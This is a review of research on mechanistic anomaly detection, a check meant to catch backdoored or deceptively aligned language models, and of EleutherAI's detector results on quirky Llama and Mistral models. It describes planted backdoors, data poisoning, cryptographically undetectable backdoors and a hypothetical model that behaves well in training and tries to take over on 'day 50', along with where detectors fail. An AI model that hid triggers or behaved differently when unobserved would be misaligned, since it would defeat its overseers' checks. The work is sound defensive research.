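# Prospects for Scaling Mechanistic Anomaly Detection to Frontier Models

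## What is mechanistic anomaly detection, and what would scaling it require?

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a proposed safety check for neural networks. A detector flags an output when the internal process that produced it differs from the processes behind outputs people already trust, without anyone having to understand either process. Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, proposed the idea in 2022 as a way to catch rare behaviour that tests miss. Several groups have since built detectors and tried them on image classifiers and fairly small language models. Frontier models, the most capable systems of their time, are much larger, usually closed, and serve very many users. It is unclear how well the approach would work on them.

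### A model that passes every test

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on applications it held back, and the decisions are as accurate as the firm promised. But the firm has built in a second mechanism that approves any application in which a few bits have been changed in the right way, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount. The firm can sell that adjustment to anyone. Random spot checks miss the mechanism because hardly any honest application contains the pattern.

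Such hidden behaviour is a backdoor, which someone has trained into the model and which appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) lists triggers for language models that range from one phrase to a combination of phrases or a whole topic. Bigger training sets do not seem to reduce the threat. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (word fragments). An attacker needed almost the same number of poisoned documents in every case, so the share of the data an attacker must control shrinks as models and their training sets grow.

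Many safety researchers worry more about a model that turns out this way with no attacker involved. On his podcast AXRP in July 2023, Daniel Filan described to Mark Xu of ARC a system that checks every day whether day 50 has come, behaves well if it has not, and tries to take over if it has. If training only runs to day 40, the system never misbehaves in training. This is called deceptive alignment, meaning that a model cooperates while there are signs that it is in training and stops when the signs are gone. Such models are hard to obtain for experiments, so researchers use backdoored models as the test case, as Keenan and colleagues explain. But in a LessWrong post on empirical research into the method, Erik Jenner and colleagues point out that a backdoored model has already produced its bad behaviour during training, while a scheming model would do so for the first time when it mattered.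 A detector that does well on backdoored models could therefore miss scheming ones.

### Christiano's definition

The founding statement, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), begins with the example of a diamond in a vault. ("ELK" is "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of extracting what a model internally represents about the world.) Cameras film the diamond, and a machine-learning system predicts very accurately what they will show over the next hour. Sometimes it predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there. At other times it predicts the same picture because a robber will tamper with the cameras or swap the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. Checking the predicted picture therefore can't show whether the real diamond will still be there.

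Normally the picture stays stable because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms, but in the robbery it stays stable because the robber noted how the diamond looked and made an object to match. Christiano proposes finding the normal reason on examples without tampering, then checking whether that reason still applies in each new case.

In general form, let $f$ be the model combined with some property of its output, such as "the diamond will appear safe", so that $f$ turns each input into a number. On a set of trusted examples $D$ this number varies around its average, $\mathbb{E}[f]$. A new input $x^*$ arrives. How much of the difference

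$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

is due to the reasons that explain the variation on $D$, and how much to something new? Suppose $f$ is the loan classifier's approval score, with an average of 0.4 on trusted applications, and a new application scores 0.99. Income, age and the size of the loan explain why trusted applications score differently from one another. If they account for only 0.05 of the 0.59 gap, the other 0.54 comes from somewhere else, and the detector should flag the case.

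The difficulty lies in defining "explain". Jenner and his collaborators concede that there is no accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism, and that finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem. ARC proposes using heuristic explanations, which are formal but unproved accounts of why a network behaves as it does. People who build detectors today use statistical stand-ins and test how well they work. Neither approach requires turning the internal process into something a human can read, the step that makes interpretability research so laborious.

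### How a detector works, and how to score it

A model's activations are the numbers its layers compute while turning an input into an output. A simple detector records the average and spread of these activations on known-good examples, then gives each new input an anomaly score based on how far its activations are from that average, relative to the spread.

The trusted set consists of known-good examples, on which the defender assumes the model behaves normally and for normal reasons. The detector's definition of normal comes entirely from this set. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice or an Alice-like character, and by a faulty rule when it named Bob or a Bob-like character. Their trusted set held only Alice-like cases from the easiest quarter of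 the questions. The test cases came from the hardest quarter and used names that were not in the trusted set. The gap is deliberate, since a real defender will also have checked the easy cases and will need help with the hard ones.

Detection can be online or offline. An online detector judges each case as it arrives, with only the trusted set for comparison. An offline detector also has the whole batch of untrusted cases, without labels, and can look for a distinct cluster among them. Johnston and colleagues compare the offline setting to gradual improvement, where some bad outputs are missed but help to catch later ones. The online setting is for failures that must not happen even once. EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, an earlier report from the group where Johnston and Belrose work, says a batch should help most when a model has few ways of going wrong, because each then appears many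 times. If every anomaly is a new type, the batch may not help.

Researchers mostly compare detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random anomalous case scores higher than a random normal one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.0. A deployer also needs to know the false-positive rate, the share of normal cases that the detector wrongly flags at the deployer's chosen threshold. Detectors with the same AUROC can have very different false-positive rates. For example, a detector that scores every anomaly just above 95% of normal cases has an AUROC of 0.95, but it catches no anomalies until it also flags 5% of normal cases. Another detector with the same AUROC might score 95% of anomalies above every normal case and the other 5% below every normal case, so it can catch 95% of anomalies with no false positives.

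### Three neighbouring ideas

Xu explained ordinary anomaly detection to Filan using the example of a widget factory. Nobody there knows exactly what a bad widget is, but most widgets are good, so the factory measures them all and discards any that lie several standard deviations from the average. The same method can find unusual inputs or outputs in an AI system. Mechanistic anomaly detection applies it to the reasoning between input and output, so it can flag different cases. Suppose a model adds two numbers larger than any it saw in training, using the method it learned there. The input is unusual but the reasoning is normal, and Xu would not want it flagged. In the reverse case, the doctored loan application looks like thousands of others, but the classifier processes it differently from all of them.

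A supervised probe also reads activations, but it is a small classifier that researchers train on labelled examples of the behaviour it must find, such as outputs marked as deceptive or honest. A probe is the natural tool when such examples exist, while mechanistic anomaly detection is for defenders who have none. Jenner and his collaborators note that labels for the untrusted cases would turn the task into ordinary supervised learning. They also acknowledge that real defenders may have a handful of anomalies, either genuine or created themselves, and that more specialised methods might do better in that case.

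Model scanning means searching for a backdoor before anyone has seen its trigger. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, participants received a model and had to determine whether it contained a backdoor or construct an input that triggered it. The Alignment Research Center post calls this finding backdoors "at rest" and contrasts it with attack detection, where the defender receives the triggering input along with the model and only has to recognise it as an attack. Christiano expected attack detection to be "radically easier". A scanner has to search all possible inputs for the trigger while the backdoor is inactive, whereas an attack detector is given the trigger and can examine the model while the backdoor is active.

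Results from cryptography partly support this expectation. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved that a malicious trainer can give any classifier a backdoor that a tester who can only query the model will never detect by finding an input where it differs from the clean version. They also proved that, for two simple kinds of network, built on random features or a single hidden layer, even a tester who sees all the weights and training data cannot tell that a backdoor exists. The proofs assume that the tester has realistic computing power, that certain standard cryptographic problems are hard, and that the attacker controls the finished model or at least the random numbers used in training. Later work, which *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reviews, extends the result to some language models but requires much stronger cryptographic assumptions.

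Because of the 2022 result, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied detection at runtime as a game. An attacker picks an honest function, receives a randomly chosen trigger, and builds a second function that agrees with the honest one almost everywhere but differs on the trigger. The defender receives either the honest function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which. An efficient defender can win for some classes of function, but not for fully general circuits of reasonable size if strong cryptographic obfuscation exists. Seeing the trigger therefore helps the defender a lot but doesn't guarantee detection. They consider it unlikely that ordinary training would produce such obfuscation, though a network might well be obfuscated in some looser sense. They also acknowledge that the game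 fits deceptive alignment imperfectly, since a model that went wrong by itself need not work with a randomly chosen trigger.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that the cryptographic worry does not apply to an attacker who can influence the model only through the labels of poisoned training data. If training on those labels installs the backdoor, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and recover the rule that decides what counts as a trigger. This helps only a defender who already has examples of the trigger, which someone facing a first attack lacks. Detection may also be unnecessary in some cases. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that a defender can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor without finding it, provided that the true labels have a suitable mathematical structure.

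### What frontier scale requires

To scale, detectors must keep working in larger models. None of the detectors that Johnston and colleagues tested on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B was effective across all models and tasks, and results were generally worse on Llama. These two models are too close in size to show a trend with scale, but if detectors are this sensitive to the choice of model, a good score on one of them is weak evidence that a detector will work on a much larger system.

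The computing has to be affordable. A developer scans a model only once, but attack detection has to run on every output for as long as the model is in service. Reading activations that the model computes anyway adds little computation. Other methods add more. For example, the detector that Keenan and colleagues built evaluates each test input under a series of slightly altered copies of the model's weights.

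False alarms have to be rare. If one output in a million is anomalous and the false-positive rate is 1%, reviewers face about 10,000 false alarms for every real one. Xu offered Filan a reason for optimism. If the trusted set holds a million examples and deployment draws from the same distribution, a detector that flags every mechanism it has never seen should have a false-positive rate of around one in a million, because any more common mechanism would already have appeared in the trusted set. This is right for any single mechanism, but if there are many harmless mechanisms, each of them rare, their combined rate could be far higher. The deployment distribution also soon changes. Xu's own example is a model that saw only dates before 2024 in training and then encounters the year 2024.

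The same problem arises in the vault example. Suppose none of the trusted examples includes an attempted robbery, and the AI now stops a robber with a clever defence. The diamond is safe, but for a reason that is absent from the trusted set, so the detector may flag the defence just as it would flag a hacked camera. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges in its post that the method may in this sense "work too well". Christiano thinks it may be acceptable to flag such cases and have someone review them when the aim is only to catch deception, but at frontier scale this review would take up people's time.

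Lastly, the trusted set has to be very clean, because the detector treats whatever it contains as normal. The post allows for some contamination by choosing a number $\varepsilon$ larger than the share of the trusted behaviour that comes from bad reasons such as tampering. Any collection of reasons that explains at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the behaviour could then be the complete list of good ones. For a new input, the detector looks for the collection that explains least of what the model did, and flags the output if it remains unexplained. This can cause false alarms. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion, and a billion equally common mechanisms keep the diamond in view, the detector can leave out any one of them, and it then cannot tell that mechanism from sensor tampering.

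Clean outputs are also not enough. In the day-50 case, every training example is harmless, yet the plan to take over is present in all of them. Xu replied that the check for day 50 always gives the same result in training, so any explanation of the good behaviour must include that result and will fail the first time the check gives a different one. For this to work, the detector must detect one changed step in a computation that otherwise runs as it did on the trusted set, and distinguish it from harmless changes such as the year becoming 2024.

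## How well do detectors that compare activations work?

The simplest detectors treat the activations from the trusted set as a cloud of points and flag new cases whose activations fall outside it. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, tried this and several more elaborate methods on language models between 2023 and 2025. The detectors scored almost perfectly on some tasks and no better than chance on others, and switching to another model of similar size could move a task from one group to the other.

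### Measuring distance from the trusted set

To build such a detector, one runs the model on every trusted example and records the activations at a chosen layer. In EleutherAI's experiments these usually came from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Every example becomes a list of a few thousand numbers, $x$. From these lists one calculates the average, $\mu$, and the covariance matrix, $\Sigma$, which records how much each number varies and which numbers rise and fall together. The anomaly score of a new case is its Mahalanobis distance from the average:

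$$d(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ shrinks differences in directions where the trusted examples vary a lot and magnifies them where the trusted examples hardly vary. Suppose there are only two activations, with an average of (0, 0), variances of 4 and 0.25, and no correlation. A new case at (3, 0) scores $\sqrt{3^2/4}=1.5$. A case at (0, 2) is closer to the average in ordinary distance but scores $\sqrt{2^2/0.25}=4$, because trusted examples typically differ from the average by only half a unit in that direction.

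The detector repeats this at each layer, then uses either a combined score or the score from a single layer. In an experiment, researchers can pick the layer that does best on labelled test cases. EleutherAI, for example, defined its "best" layer as the one with the highest average AUROC across all its datasets. A defender who has never seen an anomaly can't pick a layer this way, so scores that combine the layers give a fairer estimate of how well the detector would work in real use.

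Mahalanobis distance works well when the trusted examples form one oval cloud. If they instead form two clusters, say one for questions answered yes and one for questions answered no, a strange case halfway between them lies at the average and scores close to zero. The local outlier factor avoids this by comparing the new case with its nearest neighbours in the trusted set. It gives a high score when those neighbours are close to one another but the new case is far from all of them. However, the detector has to store the activations of the whole trusted set.

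The "quantum entropy" score is for offline detection. EleutherAI credits it to Erik Jenner, who adapted a defence against poisoned training data that Jonathan Hayase and colleagues published in 2021. The detector rescales the untrusted batch using the trusted covariance, so that trusted data would have a variance of 1 in every direction. If the batch varies much more than that in some direction, a cluster of anomalies may be the cause. The final score combines the ordinary Mahalanobis distance with the distance along the direction of greatest excess variance.

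Detecting anomalies by the variance they add to a batch works best when they are common. If half the batch lies six units away from the rest in some direction, the variance in that direction rises from 1 to 10, but if only one case in a million does, it rises by about 0.00004. Hayase and colleagues assumed that anomalies would be rare. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that their own test data reverses this assumption, so their offline results apply to a batch in which the model misbehaves often.

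Attribution patching is the most mechanistic of the methods, since it estimates which parts of the network an answer depends on. The direct way to find out is to replace the output of one component with something else, run the model again, and see how the answer changes. That takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the changes from a single gradient calculation. If a component's output is $o$, its replacement is $o'$, and $S$ is the quantity of interest, then

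$$\Delta S \approx (o'-o)^\top \frac{\partial S}{\partial o}$$

Here $S$ was the gap between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" as the next word. Johnston and colleagues mostly replaced the output of each attention head, a component that moves information between words, with that head's average output. If the replacement lowers one number in the output by 2, and $S$ rises by 0.3 for each unit of that number, the estimated change in $S$ is −0.6. They then applied Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor, as before, to the list of estimated effects for each case. In a variant called probe shift, they estimated the effect on a small probe that predicts the model's answer from an intermediate layer.

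### When the detector can read the name

The quirky models come from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (December 2023), in which Alex Mallen, Madeline Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make systematic errors on maths questions if and only if the prompt contained the word "Bob". They trained a probe at each layer to predict the model's answer, using only Alice's easy questions. They then scored each new case by how unusual its set of predictions was. This separated Bob's cases from Alice's with an AUROC above 0.99. EleutherAI reports an average AUROC of 0.95 across maths and other subjects, and close to 0.99 on the tasks where the model had strongly learned the quirk.

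These figures overstate how well the detector works. Every trusted prompt contained "Alice" and no anomalous prompt did, so a detector could get a perfect score just by detecting that a familiar word was missing. That would be ordinary anomaly detection on the input, and real triggers are likely to be much subtler than one fixed name.

In 2024 EleutherAI therefore replaced the two names with sixteen Alice-like and sixteen Bob-like ones. None of the names in the test appeared in the trusted set, so a detector could no longer identify the anomalies by novelty alone. The probe-based method from 2023 did significantly worse on the new prompts. Johnston and colleagues made the same comparison for plain Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B. The extra names made detection worse or no better on every task except modular addition (sums that wrap around at a fixed number, like hours on a clock), and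 much worse on many tasks.

Average scores on Mistral were still fairly high. The best online detector in the 2024 update was Mahalanobis distance on activations, at 0.87, and the best offline one was quantum entropy, at 0.94. Scores on individual tasks were rarely close to these averages. Mahalanobis distance scored at least 0.988 on seven of the ten tasks but did poorly on the other three: sentiment (judging whether a text is positive or negative), natural language inference, or NLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), and SciQ (answering science questions).

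When the test questions are harder than the trusted ones, even normal activations can differ from the trusted ones, as plots from the population task show. In this task, the model judges whether a given character thinks a city has more than a certain number of inhabitants, and smaller cities count as harder. At layer 16, the direction in which the activations varied most separated normal cases from anomalous ones. The next direction separated the easy trusted questions from the hard questions that the model answered normally. EleutherAI suggests that this second direction may track the size of the city. A detector that measures distance penalises movement in both directions, although only the first is related to Bob. Despite this, the combined score reached an AUROC of 1.0 on Mistral.

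EleutherAI also tried Mahalanobis distance on image classifiers, using pictures altered to fool them. The AUROC was around 0.8 for a standard classifier, but no better than chance for one trained to resist such alterations. The group did not test whether an attacker could also fool the detector.

### The same detectors on a second model

EleutherAI developed its methods on Mistral 7B and held back Llama 3.1 8B for validation, according to its *MAD research update 2*. The Llama results are therefore the better guide to how these detectors perform on a model not used to design them. Johnston and colleagues presented results for both models at a workshop of ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference.

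Online, Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. Offline, quantum entropy averaged 0.936 and 0.791. The 2024 update had reported 0.871 for Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, so gaps of a few hundredths are weak evidence that one detector is better than another. Having the whole batch also did not always improve the score. Two other offline detectors, which fit bell-shaped distributions to the trusted and untrusted data and compare the fits, averaged 0.828 and 0.778 on Mistral, about the same as the online detectors or worse.

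Johnston and colleagues' results by task show which tasks account for the difference between the models. The online columns give the average score of all the online detectors.

| Task | Mistral, online | Llama, online | Mistral, quantum entropy | Llama, quantum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
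| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 | – | 1.000 |
| Population | 0.909 | 0.494 | 1.000 | 0.538 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.524 | 1.000 | 0.622 |
| NLI | 0.736 | 0.529 | 0.814 | 0.571 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.975 | 0.789 |
| SciQ | 0.524 | 0.415 | 0.637 | 0.386 |

On Llama, every arithmetic task averages between 0.89 and 0.97 online, while the other five tasks are all close to chance or below it, so the overall average of 0.741 is not typical of either group.

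Some of the low scores come from tasks where the detectors had no anomalous process to find, because fine-tuning had failed to make the model treat Bob-like names differently. On the hard test questions, this happened with Llama on hemisphere, NLI and SciQ. Johnston and colleagues state that they excluded fine-tunes that had not learned the quirk, yet their Llama averages equal the mean over all ten tasks. Leaving out those three tasks would raise the averages to about 0.86 online and 0.90 offline, though five of the seven remaining tasks are arithmetic.

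Population and sentiment are a cleaner comparison, because Llama did learn to answer differently for the two groups of names on both tasks. Online Mahalanobis distance scored 0.491 on population and 0.541 on sentiment, about what guessing would give. Quantum entropy scored 0.789 on sentiment but only 0.538 on population, where its score with Mistral was perfect. Llama's quirks were weaker than Mistral's, in that it was less confident in its answers and leaned further towards the truth on Bob's questions. But EleutherAI considers Llama "still unambiguously quirky" and concludes that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods do not reliably detect.

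SciQ and population had another fault. In SciQ, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, and population had a similar reversal. A detector fitted only to cases where the model answers "true" may well flag a correct "false" as anomalous, which could explain why several SciQ scores are well below 0.5. Johnston and colleagues had not intended such an extreme shift, but they kept the datasets to see how the detectors would handle it. Detectors on Mistral still did well on population.

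### What the scores depend on

EleutherAI looked for something that would explain why a detector worked in one place and failed in another. The strength of the quirk was only a partial answer. On Llama, weaker quirks did tend to go with poorer detection, but sentiment combined a strong quirk with poor detection, and modular addition on Mistral combined a weak quirk with very good detection. A much better predictor was how far apart the two kinds of case lay in the activations:

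$$S_i=\frac{\lVert\mu_i^{\text{Alice}}-\mu_i^{\text{Bob}}\rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}\,\Sigma_i}$$

The numerator is the squared distance between the average Alice-like and the average Bob-like activations at layer $i$. The denominator is the total variance of the test cases at that layer. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, so that the distance between the averages was less than a tenth of the overall spread. Few detectors did badly when the ratio was above 0.1, though SciQ was a notable exception. The averages were less separated in Llama than in Mistral.

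Calculating this ratio requires knowing which cases are anomalous, so a defender with only a trusted set can't tell in advance whether the detector will work on their model. EleutherAI checked whether the variance of the model's outputs, which can be calculated without that knowledge, could stand in for the ratio. Output variance accounted for only about a fifth of the differences in separation ($R^2 = 0.21$).

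It is also unclear whether the detectors score highly because they detect a faulty rule. Johnston and colleagues list modular addition among the tasks on which Mistral did not learn to behave differently for Bob-like names, yet quantum entropy perfectly separated those names from the Alice-like ones. If the model was barely using the faulty rule, the detector was presumably responding to something else, perhaps a representation of the name's group. Such a detector could still be useful in practice, since a backdoored model must also represent its trigger somehow. But the result is weaker evidence that the detector can identify a bad reason for an answer.

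More encouragingly, the detectors do not depend on the answer being wrong. Bob's rule often happens to give the correct answer, and Johnston and colleagues scored those cases separately from the ones where Alice and Bob disagree. On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance reached 0.828 where the two agree and 0.790 where they disagree, while quantum entropy reached 0.926 and 0.964. Christiano wanted detectors to flag correct answers that came from the wrong process, as these appear to do, although sensitivity to the type of name would produce the same pattern.

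### Why more mechanistic features did not help

Attribution patching should in principle come closer to Christiano's idea than raw activations do. EleutherAI pointed out that a quirky model might compute both Alice's answer and Bob's for every question and pick one at the end. Its activations could then look much alike whether the prompt named Alice or Bob, but interfering with the part that computes Bob's answer would change the output only when the prompt named Bob.

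On average, attribution and probe shift features did not reliably outperform plain activations. With the local outlier factor on Mistral, probe shift scored 0.852, attribution 0.850 and activations 0.846. With the same method on Llama, activations scored highest at 0.762, followed by probe shift at 0.737 and attribution at 0.730. Mahalanobis distance on Llama produced a wider gap, with activations at 0.741 and attribution at 0.639.

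Attribution patching did pick up something different, however. Across tasks and layers, the scores of the two activation-based detectors had a correlation of 0.97, but the correlation between activations with Mahalanobis distance and attribution with the local outlier factor was only 0.60. With the local outlier factor on Mistral's NLI task, attribution scored 0.957 and activations scored 0.513. On Llama's sentiment task, probe shift scored 0.741 and activations scored 0.488. Neither gain carried over to the other model. Attribution scored 0.553 on Llama's NLI task, though the quirk was missing there, and probe shift scored 0.409 on Mistral's sentiment task, which is worse than guessing. A defender would therefore not know which kind of feature to rely on for a new task.

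EleutherAI tried combining activations and attribution in two ways on Mistral. Joining the two lists of features before scoring gave an average of 0.850, and averaging the two anomaly scores gave 0.843, both below the 0.871 for activations alone. On NLI, attribution alone scored 0.908, but the joined lists scored only 0.468, probably because activations contribute thousands of numbers per layer and attribution only one for each attention head, which obscures the useful signal. Averaging the anomaly scores preserved the gain on NLI but gave worse results elsewhere.

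Part of the problem may be that the main attribution features came from patching attention heads. In a separate test, EleutherAI swapped activations between prompts that were identical except for an Alice-like or Bob-like name, and estimated the effect of every connection between components. For several tasks, one connection between the feed-forward blocks of the last two layers seemed to play a large part in the switch. Patching attention heads could not have revealed this connection, because feed-forward blocks are the models' other main component. The test isn't a usable detector, because it needs known examples of the anomaly, but it suggests that the main attribution features missed an important part of the mechanism. EleutherAI also thought that attribution might need more sophisticated scoring rules, and that neither the raw activations nor the list of effects was necessarily a good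 set of coordinates for measuring distance.

More elaborate statistics on the activations did not help much either. A normalising flow is a network that learns to transform a complicated distribution into a simple one, which makes unusual points easier to identify. EleutherAI trained its flows on the original Llama, before the quirky fine-tuning. Scoring cases by how improbable they were under the flow gave an average of 0.581. Applying Mahalanobis distance to the transformed activations gave 0.737, practically the same as on the raw ones. EleutherAI suspects that the fine-tuning or the unusual prompts had shifted the activations away from what the flow had learned. Other detectors could have the same problem, because developers fine-tune their models repeatedly, and a record of normal activations made before one round may be wrong after it. Features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that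 rewrites activations as a combination of learned features, also reached no more than 0.737 on Llama.

Two methods that drop the comparison with the trusted set did even worse. Researchers at Anthropic had caught models with planted deceptive behaviour using a probe trained on generic contrasting statements. Johnston and colleagues trained a similar probe to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, on the theory that Bob's errors resemble misconceptions. It averaged 0.642 on Mistral. The second method suggested the answer "no" in the prompt and measured how far the model's answer moved, and it averaged 0.506.

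### Low stakes and high stakes

Johnston and colleagues conclude that simple detectors may generally work as weak detectors. At an AUROC of 0.816, a detector still ranks a random normal case as more suspicious than a random anomaly about 18% of the time. That can be good enough for their intended use, where people investigate or discard suspicious examples among a model's training signals, because losing some good examples does little harm. They think high-stakes use will probably require better detectors and better tests.

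Johnston and colleagues doubt the tests as much as the detectors. The tasks are simple, the triggers are names, and results varied so much across tasks and models that they would not rule out the detectors performing no better than chance on a real problem. They recommend benchmarks much closer to the intended use. EleutherAI made mechanistic anomaly detection a lower priority and said it might return to it if it found a compelling and significantly new approach.

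## Do sparse-autoencoder features make better detectors?

EleutherAI doubted that raw activations were the right representation for measuring how unusual a case is. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the thousands of numbers at a layer as a short list of active features, many of which a person can name. On Llama 3.1 8B, detectors that used these features scored about the same as those that used raw activations, and failed on the same tasks. A 2026 detector that uses sparse-autoencoder features does slightly better than one that uses raw activations, but its task was to spot unsafe requests, not backdoors.

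### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single number in a model's activations rarely has one clear meaning. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a layer represents many more features than it has numbers, that each feature has its own direction, and that only a few features are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a small network meant to recover these directions from unlabeled activations. In early work on small models, researchers found features for DNA sequences and legal terminology.

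It has two layers, an encoder and a decoder, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write as

$$z=f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations. The encoder turns it into $z$, which has one number for every feature in the dictionary. The function $f$ is the sparsity rule, which sets most of those numbers to zero. In a top-k autoencoder, the type EleutherAI used, $f$ keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions of the active features. If only two features are active, with values 3 and 0.5, the result is $\hat{x}=3d_1+0.5d_2$, plus a constant. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to bring $\hat{x}$ as close as possible to $x$.

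The dictionary usually has many more features than the layer has dimensions. For Llama 3 8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 131,072 features and allowed between 80 and 320 of them to be active at a time.

Sparse-autoencoder features look useful for anomaly detection because a detector can flag any feature that never activated on trusted examples. This could catch a backdoor if the dictionary contains a feature for its trigger and no trusted example activates that feature. Plain activations are almost never exactly zero, so a detector that uses them has to judge whether their values are unusual. Features may also come with readable labels, which researchers write by looking at the texts that activate each feature most. A reviewer could use these labels to see whether an alarm came from a hidden instruction or just from an unfamiliar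 city.

### Two scores on Llama

Johnston and colleagues tried two scores based on these features on their quirky Llama models. One, which they call $L_0$ distance, counts the features that are active in a new case but were never active on the trusted set. Suppose the trusted examples activate 3,000 features between them. If a new case activates 60 features and four are outside those 3,000, its score is 4, however strongly the four are active.

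The other score is a Mahalanobis distance that treats the features as independent:

$$d(z)=\sqrt{\sum_j \frac{(z_j-\mu_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2}}$$

where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the average and standard deviation of feature $j$ on the trusted set. This ignores which features usually occur together. In return, the detector doesn't need a full covariance matrix, which would have about 17 billion entries for a dictionary of 131,072 features.

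The table gives the AUROC of each detector on Llama after combining the layers.

| Task | Plain activations, Mahalanobis | Count of unseen features | Features treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.964 | 0.986 | 0.983 |
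| Population | 0.491 | 0.481 | 0.486 |
| Sentiment | 0.541 | 0.454 | 0.432 |
| Hemisphere | 0.517 | 0.501 | 0.508 |
| NLI | 0.532 | 0.496 | 0.483 |
| SciQ | 0.365 | 0.455 | 0.393 |
| Average | 0.741 | 0.737 | 0.729 |

Llama never learned the quirks for hemisphere, NLI and SciQ. Without those three, the averages rise to about 0.86 for plain activations, 0.85 for the count and 0.84 for the independent features, so the order stays the same. Both feature scores were slightly worse than guessing on population and sentiment, even though Llama did learn those quirks.

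The comparison put the sparse-autoencoder features at some disadvantage. EleutherAI used autoencoders trained on the base version of Llama, before the fine-tuning that made it quirky, and had them only for layers 23 and 29, while the detectors on plain activations covered more layers.

### Why the features did not help

Lost information can't be the main reason for the failures on population and sentiment, because plain activations have lost nothing and did hardly better. The dictionaries may still have lost relevant information, since $\hat{x}$ never matches $x$ exactly, and the loss can be large. Sharkey and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a test in which researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features. The altered model predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's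 compute.

The dictionaries may also have lacked features for behaviour that Llama learned later, during fine-tuning. Sharkey and colleagues cite a similar case where dictionaries trained on general text had no good features for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries trained on chats did. But Llama learned its arithmetic quirks in the same kind of fine-tuning, and detectors using the old dictionaries still caught those almost perfectly, probably by responding to features that the base model already had. A dictionary trained on the quirky model might do better on population and sentiment, but Johnston and colleagues did not try one.

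Retraining may not solve the problem, because dictionaries tend to miss rare features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at once. When all the features were equally common, a top-k autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. When some were far more common than others, as in real models, it recovered 43%, and three other leading types recovered 7–9%. Almost all the features they recovered were among the most common. All four types still explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, so a dictionary can reconstruct activations well while missing most of their features. A backdoor's trigger is rare by design, and a dictionary trained only on trusted data has no chance to learn it.

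EleutherAI's results fit best with all these detectors depending on the same signal. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the feature count and of Mahalanobis distance on plain activations had a correlation of 0.99. Much of this correlation arises because nearly every detector worked on arithmetic and nearly none worked on the other tasks. It also doesn't show that the two detectors flag the same individual cases. But EleutherAI's normalising flow, a very different transformation, also matched plain activations task by task. Each dictionary feature is a weighted sum of activations followed by a cut-off, so if two groups of cases barely differ in their activations, most features will barely differ either.

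Some difference must exist, since Llama gave the two groups different answers on population and sentiment. But a detector without labels has no basis for weighting this difference more heavily than others. An unfamiliar city in a harder test question could activate new features, just as an unfamiliar kind of name could. If a harmless case activates five new features because of its topic, one more for Bob makes little difference to the count.

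### Active features and active mechanisms

Sharkey and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that current dictionary methods "identify active latents, but not active mechanisms". A latent is a dictionary feature, while the mechanisms are in the network's weights, which determine how one set of features produces the next. A dictionary describes what is present at a layer but not how the model uses it. In the loan example, features for income, age and loan size could be active on both an honest application and a doctored one, and the anomaly is that approval of the doctored one no longer depends on them.

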